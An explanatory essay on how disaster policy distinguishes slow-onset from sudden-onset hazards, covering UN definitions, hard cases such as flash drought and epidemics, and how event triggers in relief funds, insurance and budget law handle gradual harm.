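# Slow-onset and sudden-onset hazards in disaster governance

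## What slow-onset and sudden-onset mean in disaster policy

Governments and aid agencies commonly divide disasters by how quickly they arrive. A flash flood is a typical sudden-onset disaster. The water reaches a town on a particular afternoon and covers an area that surveyors can map, and within about a week officials can give rough figures for the dead, the homeless and the wrecked houses. A four-year drought is a typical slow-onset disaster. Rainfall drops below its long-run average in one season, recovers a little, then drops again. Wells fail one at a time, farmers sell animals, and some families leave. By the third year the harm may exceed the flood's, yet nobody can say what day the drought began, and people will disagree about which of the lost farms would have failed anyway.

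Much of disaster law and finance depends on an event that someone can name and date. This is easy for a flood, but a drought qualifies only after someone has decided when it started and ended and which losses to attribute to it.

### The basic terms

Most of the shared vocabulary comes from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), the UN body that helps states lower their disaster risk. A working group of government-nominated experts drew up the current definitions, and the UN General Assembly adopted the group's report in February 2017. UNDRR's *Hazard* entry defines a hazard, the broadest term, as "a process, phenomenon or human activity" that may kill or injure people, damage property, disrupt society and the economy, or degrade the environment. The word refers to what could happen, so a flood plain has a flood hazard even in a year when the river does not flood.

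A hazardous event is a hazard that actually occurs. UNDRR's *Hazardous event* (2017) entry defines it as occurring in "a particular place during a particular period of time". The definition does not require the period to be short, so a drought can be a hazardous event if someone specifies the region and the years.

UNDRR's *Disaster* entry defines a disaster as "a serious disruption of the functioning of a community or a society", at any scale, that occurs when hazardous events interact with people's exposure, vulnerability and capacity to cope. An earthquake under an empty desert is therefore a hazardous event but not a disaster. UNDRR adds that people sometimes use "emergency" to mean a disaster, especially in health and industrial cases, although an emergency can also involve an event that doesn't seriously disrupt a community.

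A declaration is a legal and administrative finding that a disaster or emergency exists, and it releases money, grants powers or imposes duties. Declarations do not always coincide with disasters. A governor can declare an emergency while a storm is still out at sea, and some communities suffer a disaster in UNDRR's sense for years without any official declaring one.

### The two kinds of onset

UNDRR defines slow-onset and sudden-onset disasters in the notes to its entry on disaster, which also cover small-scale and large-scale disasters and frequent and infrequent ones. A slow-onset disaster is "one that emerges gradually over time", with drought, desertification, sea-level rise and epidemic disease as examples. A sudden-onset disaster is set off by a hazardous event that "emerges quickly or unexpectedly". UNDRR's examples are earthquake, volcanic eruption, flash flood, chemical explosion,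 critical infrastructure failure and transport accident.

These definitions are loose, and neither specifies a time in hours, days or months. A disaster can count as sudden-onset because it arrives quickly or because it is unexpected, and these two tests can give different answers. For example, a cyclone that forecasters have tracked for a week arrives quickly but is expected. UNDRR classes epidemic disease as slow-onset without giving a reason, which many readers will find odd because an outbreak can go from a handful of cases to full hospitals within weeks. Onset is also separate from duration. An earthquake that shakes for about a minute can leave people homeless for a decade, but it is still a sudden-onset disaster.

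UNDRR also uses the word "event" in defining sudden-onset disasters but not slow-onset ones. Under its general definition, however, every disaster arises from hazardous events. Read strictly, this means a slow-onset disaster also needs an event with a place and a period. An analyst can work around this for drought by choosing dates, but sea-level rise is harder because its period has no foreseeable end.

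UNDRR treats sea-level rise inconsistently. It lists sea-level rise as an example of a slow-onset disaster, but its entry on hazard groups it with soil degradation, deforestation, loss of biodiversity and salinization as processes that "may be termed drivers of hazard and risk rather than hazards in themselves". On that reading, sea-level rise can cause a disaster without being a hazard. An agency whose mandate covers "hazards" could use the passage to argue that a village losing land to the sea is another agency's responsibility.

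In strict UN usage, "slow-onset" and "sudden-onset" describe disasters rather than hazards. In its entry on hazard, UNDRR characterizes hazards by location, intensity or magnitude, frequency and probability, but not by speed. However, "slow-onset hazard" is a common phrase, and PreventionWeb, UNDRR's information site for the field, includes "speed of onset" among the ways hazards differ. Climate negotiators speak of "slow onset events" and have their own list of them.

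### The Sendai Framework

The notes on onset exist because of one clause in the UN General Assembly's *Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction 2015–2030* (2015). States adopted the framework, which is not a treaty, at a UN conference in Sendai, Japan, on 18 March 2015, and the General Assembly endorsed it by resolution that June. It replaced the Hyogo Framework for Action, which ran from 2005 to 2015. It commits states to a common goal, seven global targets and four priorities: understanding disaster risk, governing it, investing to reduce it, and preparing for response and recovery.

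Paragraph 15 applies the framework to "small-scale and large-scale, frequent and infrequent, sudden and slow-onset disasters", whether the hazards behind them are natural or man-made, so droughts and earthquakes formally have the same standing.

None of the seven targets distinguishes between slow-onset and sudden-onset disasters. States agreed to reduce deaths, the number of people affected, direct economic loss relative to GDP, and damage to infrastructure and basic services. They also agreed to increase international support for developing countries, access to early warning, and the number of countries with risk reduction strategies. The duties under the four priorities do not distinguish by onset either, though some suit gradual hazards well. States should strengthen baselines, the normal levels used to judge change, and build risk assessment into the management of drylands and other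 drought-prone areas. No target, deadline or duty is specific to slow-onset disasters.

That is a little surprising given paragraph 4, the only other place where the term occurs. There the states wrote that recurring small disasters and slow-onset disasters especially affect households, communities and small and medium-sized firms, "constituting a high percentage of all losses", though they gave no figure. The even-handed drafting that followed is defensible, since separate slow-onset targets might have been treated as less important. But a target for deaths or losses covers only what governments can attribute to a disaster, which they can do much more easily for a flood than for a drought. The framework's instruction on record-keeping also suits floods better. Paragraph 24(d) asks states to record and account for losses "in the context of event-specific hazard-exposure and vulnerability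 information". Officials recording a drought must first define the event, which they don't have to do for a flood, and the total depends on their definition.

States named climate change as one of the drivers of disaster risk, but they also added a footnote saying that the climate issues in the text remain within the mandate of the UN climate convention. Sea-level rise and desertification therefore fall partly under other negotiators, who use different terms.

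### How "event" moved through the UN definitions

Hazards were once defined in terms of events. The UN Department of Humanitarian Affairs' *Internationally agreed glossary of basic terms related to Disaster Management* (1992) defined a hazard as "a threatening event", or as the probability that a potentially damaging phenomenon would occur "within a given time period and area". Both definitions set bounds in time and space, so neither obviously covered a process without clear limits, such as soil slowly turning to dust.

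The glossary also covers gradual harm, with entries for acid rain, climatic change, crop failure, and a ratio of rainfall to potential evaporation and plant water loss that serves as an index of agricultural drought. The compilers probably defined disaster as an event partly because they wanted "rapid and unequivocal communication" among the people and institutions that respond to disasters, as well as those that work on prevention. They also divided disaster response into immediate intervention over days or weeks, restoration of society's basic functions over weeks to months, and reconstruction over months to years, back to the "predisaster state". This timeline needs a starting point, but after four years of drought it is unclear which year would count as the state to return to.

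The dictionary's first draft contained about 350 terms, and experts met in Prague in September 1991 to settle the disputed ones. The introduction to the finished dictionary warns that differences over words like "mitigation" and "preparedness" can affect how countries and international bodies organize their disaster work.

Later definitions gradually loosened the tie between hazards and events. The Hyogo Framework's definition still began with "a potentially damaging physical event", but it also included phenomena and human activity, and it allowed that hazards "can include latent conditions that may represent future threats", as the UN General Assembly recalled in a footnote to the Sendai text. In 2009 the UN's disaster office dropped "event" from the definition and added "substance" and "condition". The negotiations before Sendai again raised the need for common, up-to-date terms, according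 to a background paper by UNISDR (now UNDRR), and the revision that followed produced the 2017 definition, which begins with "process". UNDRR's *Hazard Definition & Classification Review* (2020) presents the inclusion of processes and activities as a widening of the field's traditional scope. Of the two, only "process" was new, since human activity was already in the Hyogo text, and "process" is the term that most clearly covers gradual change.

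However, the bounds of place and period moved from the definition of "hazard" to that of "hazardous event", and the definition of disaster refers to hazardous events. A slow process can therefore now be a hazard without dates, but it still needs them to count as the cause of a disaster.

UNDRR and the International Science Council (ISC), a worldwide federation of scientific bodies, turned the 2017 definition into a working list. To keep the list finite, their technical group included a hazard only if it could affect a community, if people could take measures before and after it, and if it had "measurable spatial and temporal components". The group left out underlying drivers of risk, such as climate change. The 2020 review describes a shift in thinking "from managing disasters as events to managing risks", but that shift is hard to put into practice in a catalogue, because each entry needs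 definable limits.

UNDRR and ISC's *Update of the UNDRR-ISC Hazard Information Profiles* (2025) is the current version of that catalogue. Its preliminary edition lists 282 hazards, down from 302 in the first edition, and sorts them into eight types (including geological, chemical, biological and technological) and 39 clusters. It does not sort them by speed of onset, and a hazard's type is a poor guide to its speed. UNDRR's examples of hydrometeorological hazards include both drought and flash floods, and its examples of technological hazards include both industrial pollution and factory explosions. The standard profile template has no line for onset either, but it does have one for a metric and a numeric limit, where these exist. That line may be more useful for gradual hazards than an onset label would be, because a threshold sets the point at which a slow process starts to count as a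 hazard.

The catalogue includes gradual processes such as permafrost loss, which has a profile in the cluster on environmental degradation. But the new material on how hazards affect one another gives more prominence to sudden links. Each updated profile has a diagram of triggering relationships, in which one hazard event sets off another. Where a hazard only makes another more likely or more severe, as drought does with wildfire, the editors mention this in the text when they have the information. UNDRR and ISC concede that the scheme is "highly simplified", and they chose it to keep the profiles practical.

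### Where the split has effects

Whether a disaster is slow or sudden in onset affects who declares it, who pays for it and which losses are counted. An official facing a flood knows when and where it happened and has people asking for help, whereas an official facing a drought has to decide when a shortage became a disaster, and can reasonably wait for rain on any given day. Where a relief fund opens only after a declaration, waiting leaves the cost with the affected households or with ordinary budgets for farming, water and welfare. Slow-onset disasters are also harder to fit into loss records. DesInventar, a widely used type of national disaster loss database, "follows an event-based recording mechanism", as UNDRR noted in 2020, and four of the seven Sendai targets rest on this sort of loss accounting. The UN's notion of damage also fits floods better than droughts. UNDRR describes disaster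 damage as what occurs "during and immediately after the disaster", usually measured in physical units such as square metres of housing or kilometres of road. It is hard to use those units to record a herd that a farmer sells at a loss in the second year of a drought.

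## Hard cases for the distinction

Disaster agencies use "slow-onset" to describe more than speed. OCHA (2011), the UN office that coordinates humanitarian aid, defines a slow-onset emergency as one that emerges gradually, often from several events together, rather than from "a single, distinct event". This definition makes claims about both speed and causes, and it implies that nobody can name the day the emergency began. All three claims are usually true of a drought, but when only some of them are true, it is unclear whether the label applies.

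### Four properties of onset

Even the rate of change, or how fast a hazard gets worse, is relative. Disaster researchers call both earthquakes and hurricanes sudden, although an earthquake is over in seconds or minutes and a hurricane takes days to approach and make landfall, as Yamori and Goltz (2021) point out in *Disasters without Borders*.

A hazard has a datable start if people looking at the same records would agree on when it began. This depends only partly on speed, since a fast change can still lack a clear first day.

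Duration is how long the hazard lasts. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) reproduces a grid that classifies crises by how fast they start and how fast they close. "Fast-burning" crises start and close fast, while "long-shadow" crises start fast but close slowly. "Cathartic" crises start slowly but close fast, and "slow-burning", or creeping, crises start and close slowly.

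Traceability means being able to attribute a particular loss to the hazard rather than to other causes. Displacement is hard to trace to slow-onset hazards. A synthesis for the UNFCCC, the UN climate convention, treats a slow-onset event as only one of many reasons people leave home. A United Nations report therefore had no global figure for people displaced by slow-onset disasters, although it cited an estimate of more than 17.2 million displacements by disasters in 2018.

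### Five cases

The table rates five cases on these properties. Rate, start and duration refer to the hazard, and traceability refers to the harm.

| Case | Rate of change | Datable start | Duration | Harm traceable to one cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash drought | Weeks | Only by a chosen index | Weeks to months, sometimes longer | Partly |
| Heatwave on a warming trend | Days | Yes, once officials set a threshold | Days to weeks, on a trend with no end in sight | In total, but seldom for one death |
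| Glacial lake outburst after decades of retreat | Decades, then hours | Yes for the flood, no for the retreat | Hours for the flood | Mostly |
| Epidemic | Few cases at first, then many | Usually only in hindsight | Months to years | Yes for infections, less so for indirect deaths |
| Earthquake in a badly built city | Seconds | Yes | Seconds to minutes, plus aftershocks | Disputed between the shaking and the buildings |

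Most droughts take a season or more to develop, but a flash drought takes only weeks because heat, wind and strong sun dry the soil while the rain fails. UNDRR gives drought as an example of a slow-onset disaster, yet a flash drought can develop faster than many epidemics. Its start is still hard to date. Researchers often look for soil moisture that drops from near normal to the driest fifth of past records within a few weeks. The date they get depends on the soil depth, the length of the record and the cut-off they use, and a farmer might instead date the same drought from the last good rain.

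A heatwave is easier to date, but only after someone has chosen a baseline, and warming moves that baseline. Suppose a city's summer highs roughly follow a bell curve with an average of 28°C and a standard deviation of 4°C. About 4 percent of summer days then exceed a threshold of 35°C. If the average rises to 29.5°C and the spread stays the same, about 8.5 percent do. To keep "heatwave" meaning the hottest 4 percent, officials would have to raise the threshold to 36.5°C, and a day at 36°C would no longer qualify although it is as dangerous to an elderly person as before. Yamori and Goltz quote the anthropologists Fiske and Marino, who make the general point that climate change "alters the underlying environmental baselines on which disasters occur".

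Heat deaths are also hard to trace. A death certificate may record heart failure and leave out the heat, so epidemiologists estimate the toll by subtracting the deaths they would have expected from the deaths that occurred. This gives a total for a city without identifying the victims. In *Introduction to Vulnerability and Risk*, a chapter of their textbook *At Risk*, Wisner, Blaikie and colleagues quote a similar warning about economic losses, that researchers usually compare a place before and after a disaster when they should compare what happened with what would have happened without the disaster.

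A glacial lake flood can be classed as slow-onset or sudden-onset, depending on when one considers it to have begun. A retreating glacier can leave a lake behind a ridge of loose rock and ice, and the lake may grow for decades. Then an avalanche falls into it, or water cuts through the ridge, and the valley below floods within hours. IDOS's *Loss and damage*, a column from a German development research institute, lists glacial retreat among slow onset impacts, whereas UNDRR's examples of sudden-onset disasters include flash floods. Both labels are reasonable, because officials may have decades to lower the lake or stop people building on the valley floor, but must plan sirens and escape routes for a flood that arrives within hours.

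Epidemics are hard to classify because growth at a constant rate can feel slow at first and sudden later. If cases double every three days, one case becomes about 1,000 after a month and about a million after two. A health minister would probably call the first month slow and the second sudden. Boin and colleagues classify epidemics inconsistently. They present COVID-19 as a creeping crisis that arrived in full view while governments failed to react, but they also list "an epidemic" beside explosions and large earthquakes as a threat that leaves little room for differing interpretations. Their account of AIDS better fits the idea of a creeping crisis. Many Americans were already dying of the disease in the early 1980s, but the Reagan administration began to treat it as a full-blown health crisis only after the actor Rock Hudson died of it in 1985. Yet doctors with a reliable test can tie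 each infection to one pathogen, so an epidemic may have a fairly clear cause even when its start is uncertain.

The earthquake is the closest of the five to the standard picture of a sudden disaster, but its harm is still harder to trace than one might expect. Wisner and colleagues report that the death toll of the 1994 Northridge earthquake in California depends on who is counting. One count found 33 deaths from direct or indirect earthquake injuries, the county coroner attributed 57 deaths to it directly or indirectly, and the US federal disaster agency paid death benefits to the survivors of more than 150 people.

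### The argument that all disasters are slow

Badly built cities also raise a more basic objection to the distinction. The disaster researcher James Lewis wrote in 1988 that all disasters are slow-onset if one relates them to local susceptibility. On this view an earthquake can be sudden, but an earthquake disaster cannot. The argument needs four premises:

1. A hazard becomes a disaster only where it meets vulnerable people.
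2. Vulnerability builds up over years or even centuries.
3. Vulnerability accounts for most of the difference between a hazard that kills thousands and a similar one that kills few.
4. A disaster begins when its main cause begins to build up.

The first premise is close to a definition, and most of the field accepts it. Wisner and colleagues express it as R = H × V, where R is the risk of disaster, H the hazard and V people's vulnerability to it. They call this a pseudo-equation because nobody measures the terms on a common scale, but multiplying them means that there is no risk if either H or V is zero. PreventionWeb's *Stop writing about Natural Disasters* makes the same point by attributing deaths and damage to what people do or fail to do.

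The second premise is also well supported. Wisner and colleagues use their Pressure and Release model to trace vulnerability from unsafe conditions, such as weak houses on a steep slope, back to economic and social pressures and then to root causes. One root cause they identify is the Spanish decision, after defeating the Aztecs in 1521, to drain a lake and build what became Mexico City on its bed. Soft lake sediment amplifies shaking, so that decision still affected who was in danger when an earthquake struck the city in 1985.

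Supporters of the third premise often cite two earthquakes from December 2003. A magnitude 6.5 earthquake in central California killed two people, and four days later a magnitude 6.6 earthquake killed roughly 25,000 in Bam, in southeast Iran. Weak mud-brick houses explain much of the difference, but exposure also differed, because the Iranian fault ran almost under the city and the Californian one lay beneath thinly populated hills. Wisner and colleagues offer broader evidence. They saw a consensus among researchers that earthquakes, eruptions, floods and cyclones had not become more numerous in recent decades, although recorded disasters and losses had risen steeply. They concluded that social factors, including population growth, must explain much of the rise. They were writing mainly about the late twentieth century, and the premise is weaker today for hazards that climate change makes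 more severe.

The argument fails at its fourth premise. A bridge may rust for thirty years and then collapse in a day. The rust explains the collapse, and inspectors should have dealt with it, but the collapse did not take thirty years. *At Risk* doesn't support the premise either. It holds that there can be no disaster where there is "a vulnerable population but no hazard event", and that a disaster occurs when many vulnerable people experience a hazard and suffer severe damage. By that account, Mexico City's site and housing were causes of a disaster that had not yet happened. Someone could save the conclusion by counting the build-up of vulnerability as part of the disaster, but then every city with unsafe housing would already be in a disaster, and relief officials would still need a separate term for the day buildings collapse.

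### Why the form of the harm still matters

The main reply to Lewis is that, although vulnerability takes time to build, people and institutions respond to harm in the form in which it reaches them. An earthquake is obvious when it happens. In a worsening food crisis, families often go hungry while they still own animals and seed, because eating them would ruin the next season and the rains might yet return. Governments face a similar choice and can also lose a great deal by waiting.

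Hsu (2019), in *Must disasters be rapidly occurring?*, defends a typology that counts disruptions as disasters whether they are concentrated in time or diffuse or recurrent, but classifies the two kinds separately. Hsu agrees that the term "disaster" needs limits but thinks it should cover slow and recurrent breakdowns, partly because people come to see them as everyday problems, which can let the damage grow further. This is plausible, but it concerns the harm such disasters could do and does not show that they cause more harm overall.

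Hsu's main opponents are the sociologists E. L. Quarantelli and Ronald Perry, who wanted a narrower category. Yamori and Goltz quote them as inclined to exclude "all very diffused events", including traditional droughts and famines and certain kinds of epidemics. They reasoned that findings about how people behave in an immediate crisis may not hold for a long, diffuse one, and that using a single label for both could lead to worse theory and plans. That is a good reason to study the two separately, but it does not settle which of them should qualify for relief.

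These positions lead to different policies. If Lewis is right, governments should put most of their effort into building codes, land policy and poverty reduction in the years before any hazard. They should also be wary of measures that deal only with the hazard. Relocation, for example, could protect people from shaking but leave them poorer. Many working-class residents of Mexico City refused to move to the outskirts after the 1985 earthquake, which Wisner and colleagues find unsurprising because poor people often depend on living near their work and can't afford long commutes. Hsu's position is compatible with these policies, but it also calls for someone to monitor harm as it builds and for an agency with a mandate to act before it becomes acute. Quarantelli and Perry's definition would leave droughts and famines mainly to ministries of agriculture, health and welfare. This could work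 where those ministries have money and authority, but Yamori and Goltz object that exclusion from the category of disaster deprives the affected communities of urgency and visibility.

### Why warnings about slow disasters often fail

Slow-onset disasters are in theory easier to manage because there is more time to prepare, but that time is usually wasted. *Overcoming barriers to proactive response in slow-onset disasters* (Staupe-Delgado, 2019), a background paper for UNDRR's 2019 global assessment of disaster risk, sets out six traits that help explain why.

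Slow-onset disasters often fall outside the mandates of specialized disaster agencies. All-hazards strategies, which use one general set of plans for every kind of disaster, are best practice for sudden disasters but generally unsuitable for slow ones. Politicians also feel less pressure to act on slow disasters, since the effects are spread over a wide area and so seem less severe. Early warning technology does not ensure early action on its own, because political and practical obstacles remain. People tend to equate "disaster" with sudden disaster, and the vast majority of research and theory deals with sudden disasters, generally the largest and most destructive in history.

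Staupe-Delgado's (2019) literature review, *Progress, traditions and future directions in research on disasters involving slow-onset hazards*, offers some evidence that researchers neglect these hazards. Most publications that mentioned them did so only to mark the limits of their own subject. The claim that all-hazards strategies suit slow-onset hazards poorly seems too broad, since an epidemic and an earthquake can both call for spare hospital beds, supply lines and a clear chain of command. How widely a hazard is dispersed also has no fixed link to its speed. A hurricane can damage several states in a day, while erosion can take decades to destroy a single village. Staupe-Delgado also notes that authorities have neglected hazards that forecasters saw only several days ahead, so slowness cannot be the whole explanation for ignored warnings. If the obstacles are mostly political and legal,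 better sensors will do little unless a government has also decided in advance who must act on the readings.

### The version that survives

The distinction is valid as a description of how harm becomes apparent, though it works better as a scale than as two categories. It applies to a particular phase of a hazard in a particular place, so an outburst flood can be sudden even though the lake grew slowly and the valley's vulnerability took generations to build.

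To apply a relief law that requires an event, officials need a date and a set of losses they can assign to the event, and a hazard's speed does not determine whether they will have either. A flash drought may have no clear date even though it develops within weeks, and a heatwave may have precise dates but no losses that officials can assign to it. A big river that rises slowly for a month can meet both requirements, because gauges record the day it passes flood stage and the water leaves a line on every house it enters.

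## How an event trigger works and why laws use one

A trigger is a condition that starts a declaration, payment or other action once someone finds that it has been met. An event trigger is met when enough harm can be attributed to a bounded event. Drafters have to specify what officials measure and over what period, the threshold, the proof of cause required, who decides whether the trigger has been met, and what action follows.

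The table applies this breakdown to three real triggers. The European Union Solidarity Fund helps states pay for recovery after large disasters, under the rules in EUR-Lex's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2012/2002* (2020). A French scheme covers houses that crack when clay soil shrinks in a drought, and Météo-France's *Rapport météorologique* (2025) applies the scheme's criteria to the weather of 2024. The last column shows the trigger in a reinsurance contract, under which other companies cover part of an insurer's losses. The insurer, Covéa, had paid claims from nurseries that closed during Covid-19, and 4 Pump Court's *Property catastrophe excess of loss reinsurance* (2024) describes the court case that followed.

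| Part | EU Solidarity Fund | French drought scheme | Covéa's reinsurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Direct damage | The year's lowest monthly soil moisture, in squares 8 km wide | Claims the insurer has paid |
| Window | None stated, but the state must apply within 12 weeks of the first damage | One year, or five years for a run of droughts | 72 to 504 hours for named perils, 168 for others |
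| Threshold | Over €3 billion in 2011 prices or 0.6% of national income, with a separate test for regions | Among the 3 driest of 30 years, or a run of less extreme years | £10 million |
| Cause | Direct consequence of a natural disaster | Drought as the determining cause of the damage | "One catastrophe" |
| Who decides | The Commission assesses, then Parliament and Council decide | The government, for each commune | The parties, or arbitrators and courts |
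| What follows | One grant towards public emergency and recovery costs | Owners can claim on their insurance | Reinsurers pay the losses above £10 million |

The French scheme is a hybrid, because officials check a soil index before anyone inspects a building for cracks. The other two schemes come close to a simple rule that the trigger is met when harm attributable to one cause reaches a set threshold within a set period. The US Stafford Act, which governs federal disaster relief, leaves more to the president's judgment.

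### Steady harm and the time window

Suppose the threshold T is 100 units of harm and the window w is 12 months. A single shock of 120 units fires the trigger at once. A slow hazard that does 8 units of harm a month for five years does 480 in total, four times as much as the shock, but it never fires the trigger because no 12-month period contains more than 96. With a 13-month window, the trigger would fire in month 13, when the running total reached 104.

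Steady harm at a rate r fires the trigger only if r × w, the harm accumulated over the window w, is at least the threshold T. If T is 100 units and the window is 12 months, a community could lose just under 100 units every year for a century without qualifying. A drafter who picks 12 months because budgets run for a year also excludes, perhaps without intending to, any slow hazard whose yearly harm stays below the threshold.

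Covéa's reinsurers relied on a window similarly. The nurseries were closed from 20 March 2020 until July and lost income throughout. The reinsurers argued that losses accrued day by day and that only those from the first 168 hours could be counted together. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal rejected this, partly because business interruption losses over 168 hours would rarely exceed £10 million. It held that each nursery's loss occurred when the closure took effect at its premises, which treats the daily losses as a single loss on a single date. If officials did the same with the slow hazard above, they would record 480 units in the first month and the trigger would fire.

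A law can also add a test with a longer window. It could require 100 units in 12 months or 200 in five years, and the slow hazard would meet the five-year test after 25 months. France did something similar in 2024. Under its main criterion, a square of land qualifies if the year's lowest soil moisture is among the three lowest in 30 years. Under an added criterion, it qualifies if the year is among the six driest and at least two of the previous four years were too. In 2024, 47 of 8,981 squares met at least one criterion, and only 17 met the main one. The change made drought damage easier to recognize, but a longer window also allows minor harm to qualify unless the threshold is higher.

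How officials group causes matters as much as the window. If they split the shock of 120 into two events of 60, neither would qualify. The Solidarity Fund's policy is to treat several events of the same kind in one area within a fairly short time as one disaster. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2013)856* (2013) applied this policy to two large earthquakes and hundreds of aftershocks in northern Italy in 2012, which together caused about €13.3 billion in damage. The grouping probably made little difference there because the total was well above Italy's threshold, but it could affect whether a disaster qualifies when the damage is closer to the threshold.

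### Baselines that move

Some triggers compare harm with a normal level instead of a fixed amount. Suppose an alarm goes off when annual harm is 20 percent above the mean of the previous five years. Harm has been steady at 100 a year and then starts to grow by 5 percent a year. By year four it is about 121.6, but the five-year mean has risen to about 106.2, so harm is only 14.5 percent above it. From year five onward, the ratio of harm to the mean is constant:

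5 ÷ (1/1.05 + 1/1.05² + 1/1.05³ + 1/1.05⁴ + 1/1.05⁵) ≈ 1.155

Harm therefore stays about 15.5 percent above the moving mean, and the alarm never goes off even though harm doubles in about 14 years. If officials had fixed the baseline at 100, the alarm would have gone off in year four. With the moving baseline, steady growth below about 6.4 percent a year never sets off the alarm.

Harm measured in money tends to grow with prices and the economy, which is a problem for a fixed baseline. The Solidarity Fund therefore sets its €3 billion threshold in constant prices and its alternative threshold at 0.6 percent of national income.

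US rules on continuous releases of hazardous substances use a moving baseline too. After its initial reports, a plant has to report only "statistically significant increases", which *Continuous Release Reporting* defines as releases above the normal range of the preceding year. The rules have no 20 percent margin, so a plant should still have to report a slow rise when it passes the old maximum. But the higher releases could then become part of the next year's normal range if they happen under normal operating conditions.

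The 30-year period that the French scheme uses for comparison also moves forward over time. If soils dry out over several decades, recent years will keep ranking among the driest and many places will qualify. If the soil then stays at that drier level for 30 years, only about one year in ten will meet the main criterion, however much damage the dry soil does.

### Speed

The most practical argument for event triggers is that officials can apply them quickly when the event is obvious. The Commission has six weeks to assess a complete application to the Solidarity Fund, and it can pay an advance before the final decision. In 2016 it paid four countries advances totalling €31.3 million within a few weeks of their applications, according to Parltrack's *European Union Solidarity Fund*.

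However, an obvious event doesn't guarantee fast payment. Italy received its main grant for the May 2012 earthquakes, more than €670 million, in December of that year, which the European Commission (2013) described as "just six months" after the disaster. For slow harm, waiting for an event can cause most of the delay. Payments are fast when the parties have agreed in advance on a measure and an amount, and they can also do this with an indicator trigger. Speed alone is therefore a weak reason to insist on an event, although an indicator trigger brings basis risk, the chance that it leads to payment without serious harm or to no payment when harm is serious.

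### Control of public spending

Legislatures also want to keep ordinary needs within ordinary budgets. US budget law, reproduced in GovInfo's *Title 2—The Congress*, defines an emergency as an "unanticipated" need for new spending to deal with loss of life or property, or a threat to national security. The underlying situation must be sudden, urgent, unforeseen and temporary, and "sudden" means "quickly coming into being or not building up over time". Congress added this definition in 2011. It closely follows a test, listed in Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Emergency Spending*, that the White House budget office proposed in 1991.

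The strongest argument for this rule is that Congress has time to budget for a need that builds up gradually. An emergency designation can exempt spending from budget enforcement rules, as the Senate Budget Committee's *Emergency Spending Designations* explains, so a loose definition would weaken the other limits on spending. If a coastal road will need replacing in ten years, legislators should weigh that project against schools and hospitals, as they would any other.

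In practice, the emergency label has not been a reliable limit. The Congressional Budget Office reported that high emergency spending in 1999 had heightened concern among lawmakers and others that the exemption served mainly to evade budget limits. Even the census, which the US Constitution requires every ten years, has been designated as emergency spending, according to Hobnob Blog's *"Emergency" Spending* (2012). Legislators can in principle fund responses to slow harm through the normal budget, but they may keep postponing that funding.

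Covering slow harm can be expensive, as in France, where the natural catastrophe scheme includes clay shrinkage as well as floods and earthquakes. A state-owned reinsurer with an unlimited state guarantee backs the scheme. The surcharge on insurance premiums that funds it was due to rise from 12 to 20 percent in January 2025, according to the Sénat. Fiscal control is therefore a better reason to cap payments for slow harm, or give them a dedicated budget, than to exclude slow harm, since a cap can limit spending whether or not there is an event.

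### Proof of cause

An event with clear limits makes it easier to separate disaster losses from losses that would have happened anyway. According to the Law Gazette, insurance lawyers understand an "occurrence" as something that happened at a particular time and place and in a particular way. Without such limits, a relief fund could pay for bad construction or neglected maintenance.

The French scheme shows how hard this is for gradual damage. A crack in a wall may come from drought, poor foundations or both. Even after the government recognizes a drought in a commune, an owner's claim can fail when the "determining cause" of the damage is assessed. A parliamentary report from the Assemblée nationale found that a high rate of claims were closed without payment at that stage, and it criticized the earlier drought criteria for excluding half of the communes. The government told a deputy in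 the Assemblée nationale's *Reconnaissance des sinistrés de la sécheresse* that it has since reduced the required rarity of a drought from once in 25 years to once in 10. This makes recognition easier, but a claim can still fail over the cause of the damage.

Courts can find that many events together caused a result, even if none was necessary or sufficient alone. In the UK Supreme Court's *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), insurers argued that Covid-19 cases near a business had not caused its losses, because the government would have imposed the same restrictions without them. The judges agreed that each case of illness was a separate occurrence, but held that all the cases existing when the government acted were equally effective causes of its action. A policyholder therefore needed to show only one case within the area its policy covered, typically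 a radius of 25 miles.

In Covéa's dispute, by contrast, the Court of Appeal let stand a finding that the whole Covid-19 outbreak was one catastrophe. Reinsurers had called it "an ongoing state of affairs", but their contract used neither "event" nor "occurrence". Both rulings interpret particular contracts, so they do not settle what a relief law should require. Still, they suggest that a law can require proof of cause without requiring a single incident. For slow harm, that might mean proof that the hazard contributed to the loss, although this test would cost more to apply and leave more room for dispute.

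### The "sudden and accidental" rule

Insurers want bounded losses for similar reasons. A company can price an accident that it expects a few customers in a thousand to have, but it cannot sensibly insure a factory against pollution that the owner knows about and chooses to continue. A standard US liability policy introduced in 1973 excluded pollution unless its release was "sudden and accidental", which led to years of litigation over the meaning of "sudden".

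IRMI's *sudden and accidental*, from an insurance reference publisher, describes two readings of "sudden". The word could mean merely that the release was unexpected, or that it happened quickly, and most courts eventually chose the second reading. In a case over a gasoline additive in groundwater, a New York court required a release "abruptly or within a short timespan", according to the New York Appellate Digest (2024). A Florida justice changed his mind and cast the deciding vote for the same reading. He wrote that he could not "wrench the words sudden and accidental to mean gradual and accidental", as quoted in PropertyCasualty360's *A Discourse on the Pollution Exclusion* (2023).

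New Mexico's Supreme Court disagreed. According to RT Specialty's *Pollution exclusion*, the court held in a case about uranium mines that "sudden" meant "unexpected", citing dictionaries and the clause's drafting history. On that view, a slow leak is covered if the owner neither expected nor intended it. The majority can reasonably answer that "accidental" already means unintended, so "sudden" would add almost nothing if it did not refer to time.

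Slow harm can be insured, though the majority may be right about the contract. US rules on liability insurance for hazardous waste facilities, as reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Definitions of terms as used in this subpart*, define a "nonsudden accidental occurrence" as one that "takes place over time and involves continuous or repeated exposure". The insurance argument therefore supports requiring a loss to be accidental much more strongly than it supports requiring it to be quick.

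### Moral hazard

If people expect compensation for a loss, they have less reason to prevent it. Economists call this moral hazard, and it may be worse for slow hazards because people have years to act. A town that knows its cliff is eroding could keep issuing building permits if it expected the state to buy the houses later.

Moral hazard depends on what people can foresee and control. Someone who builds on a flood plain can predict a flood without knowing its date, and an event trigger pays for that loss. It may also reward waiting, since money becomes available only after the damage. For "progressively unfolding" disasters, the Solidarity Fund's 12-week application deadline can run from the authorities' first official action against the effects. This accommodates droughts, but a government that acts early might start the 12-week period before it can show enough damage. In justified cases,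 it can add information later.

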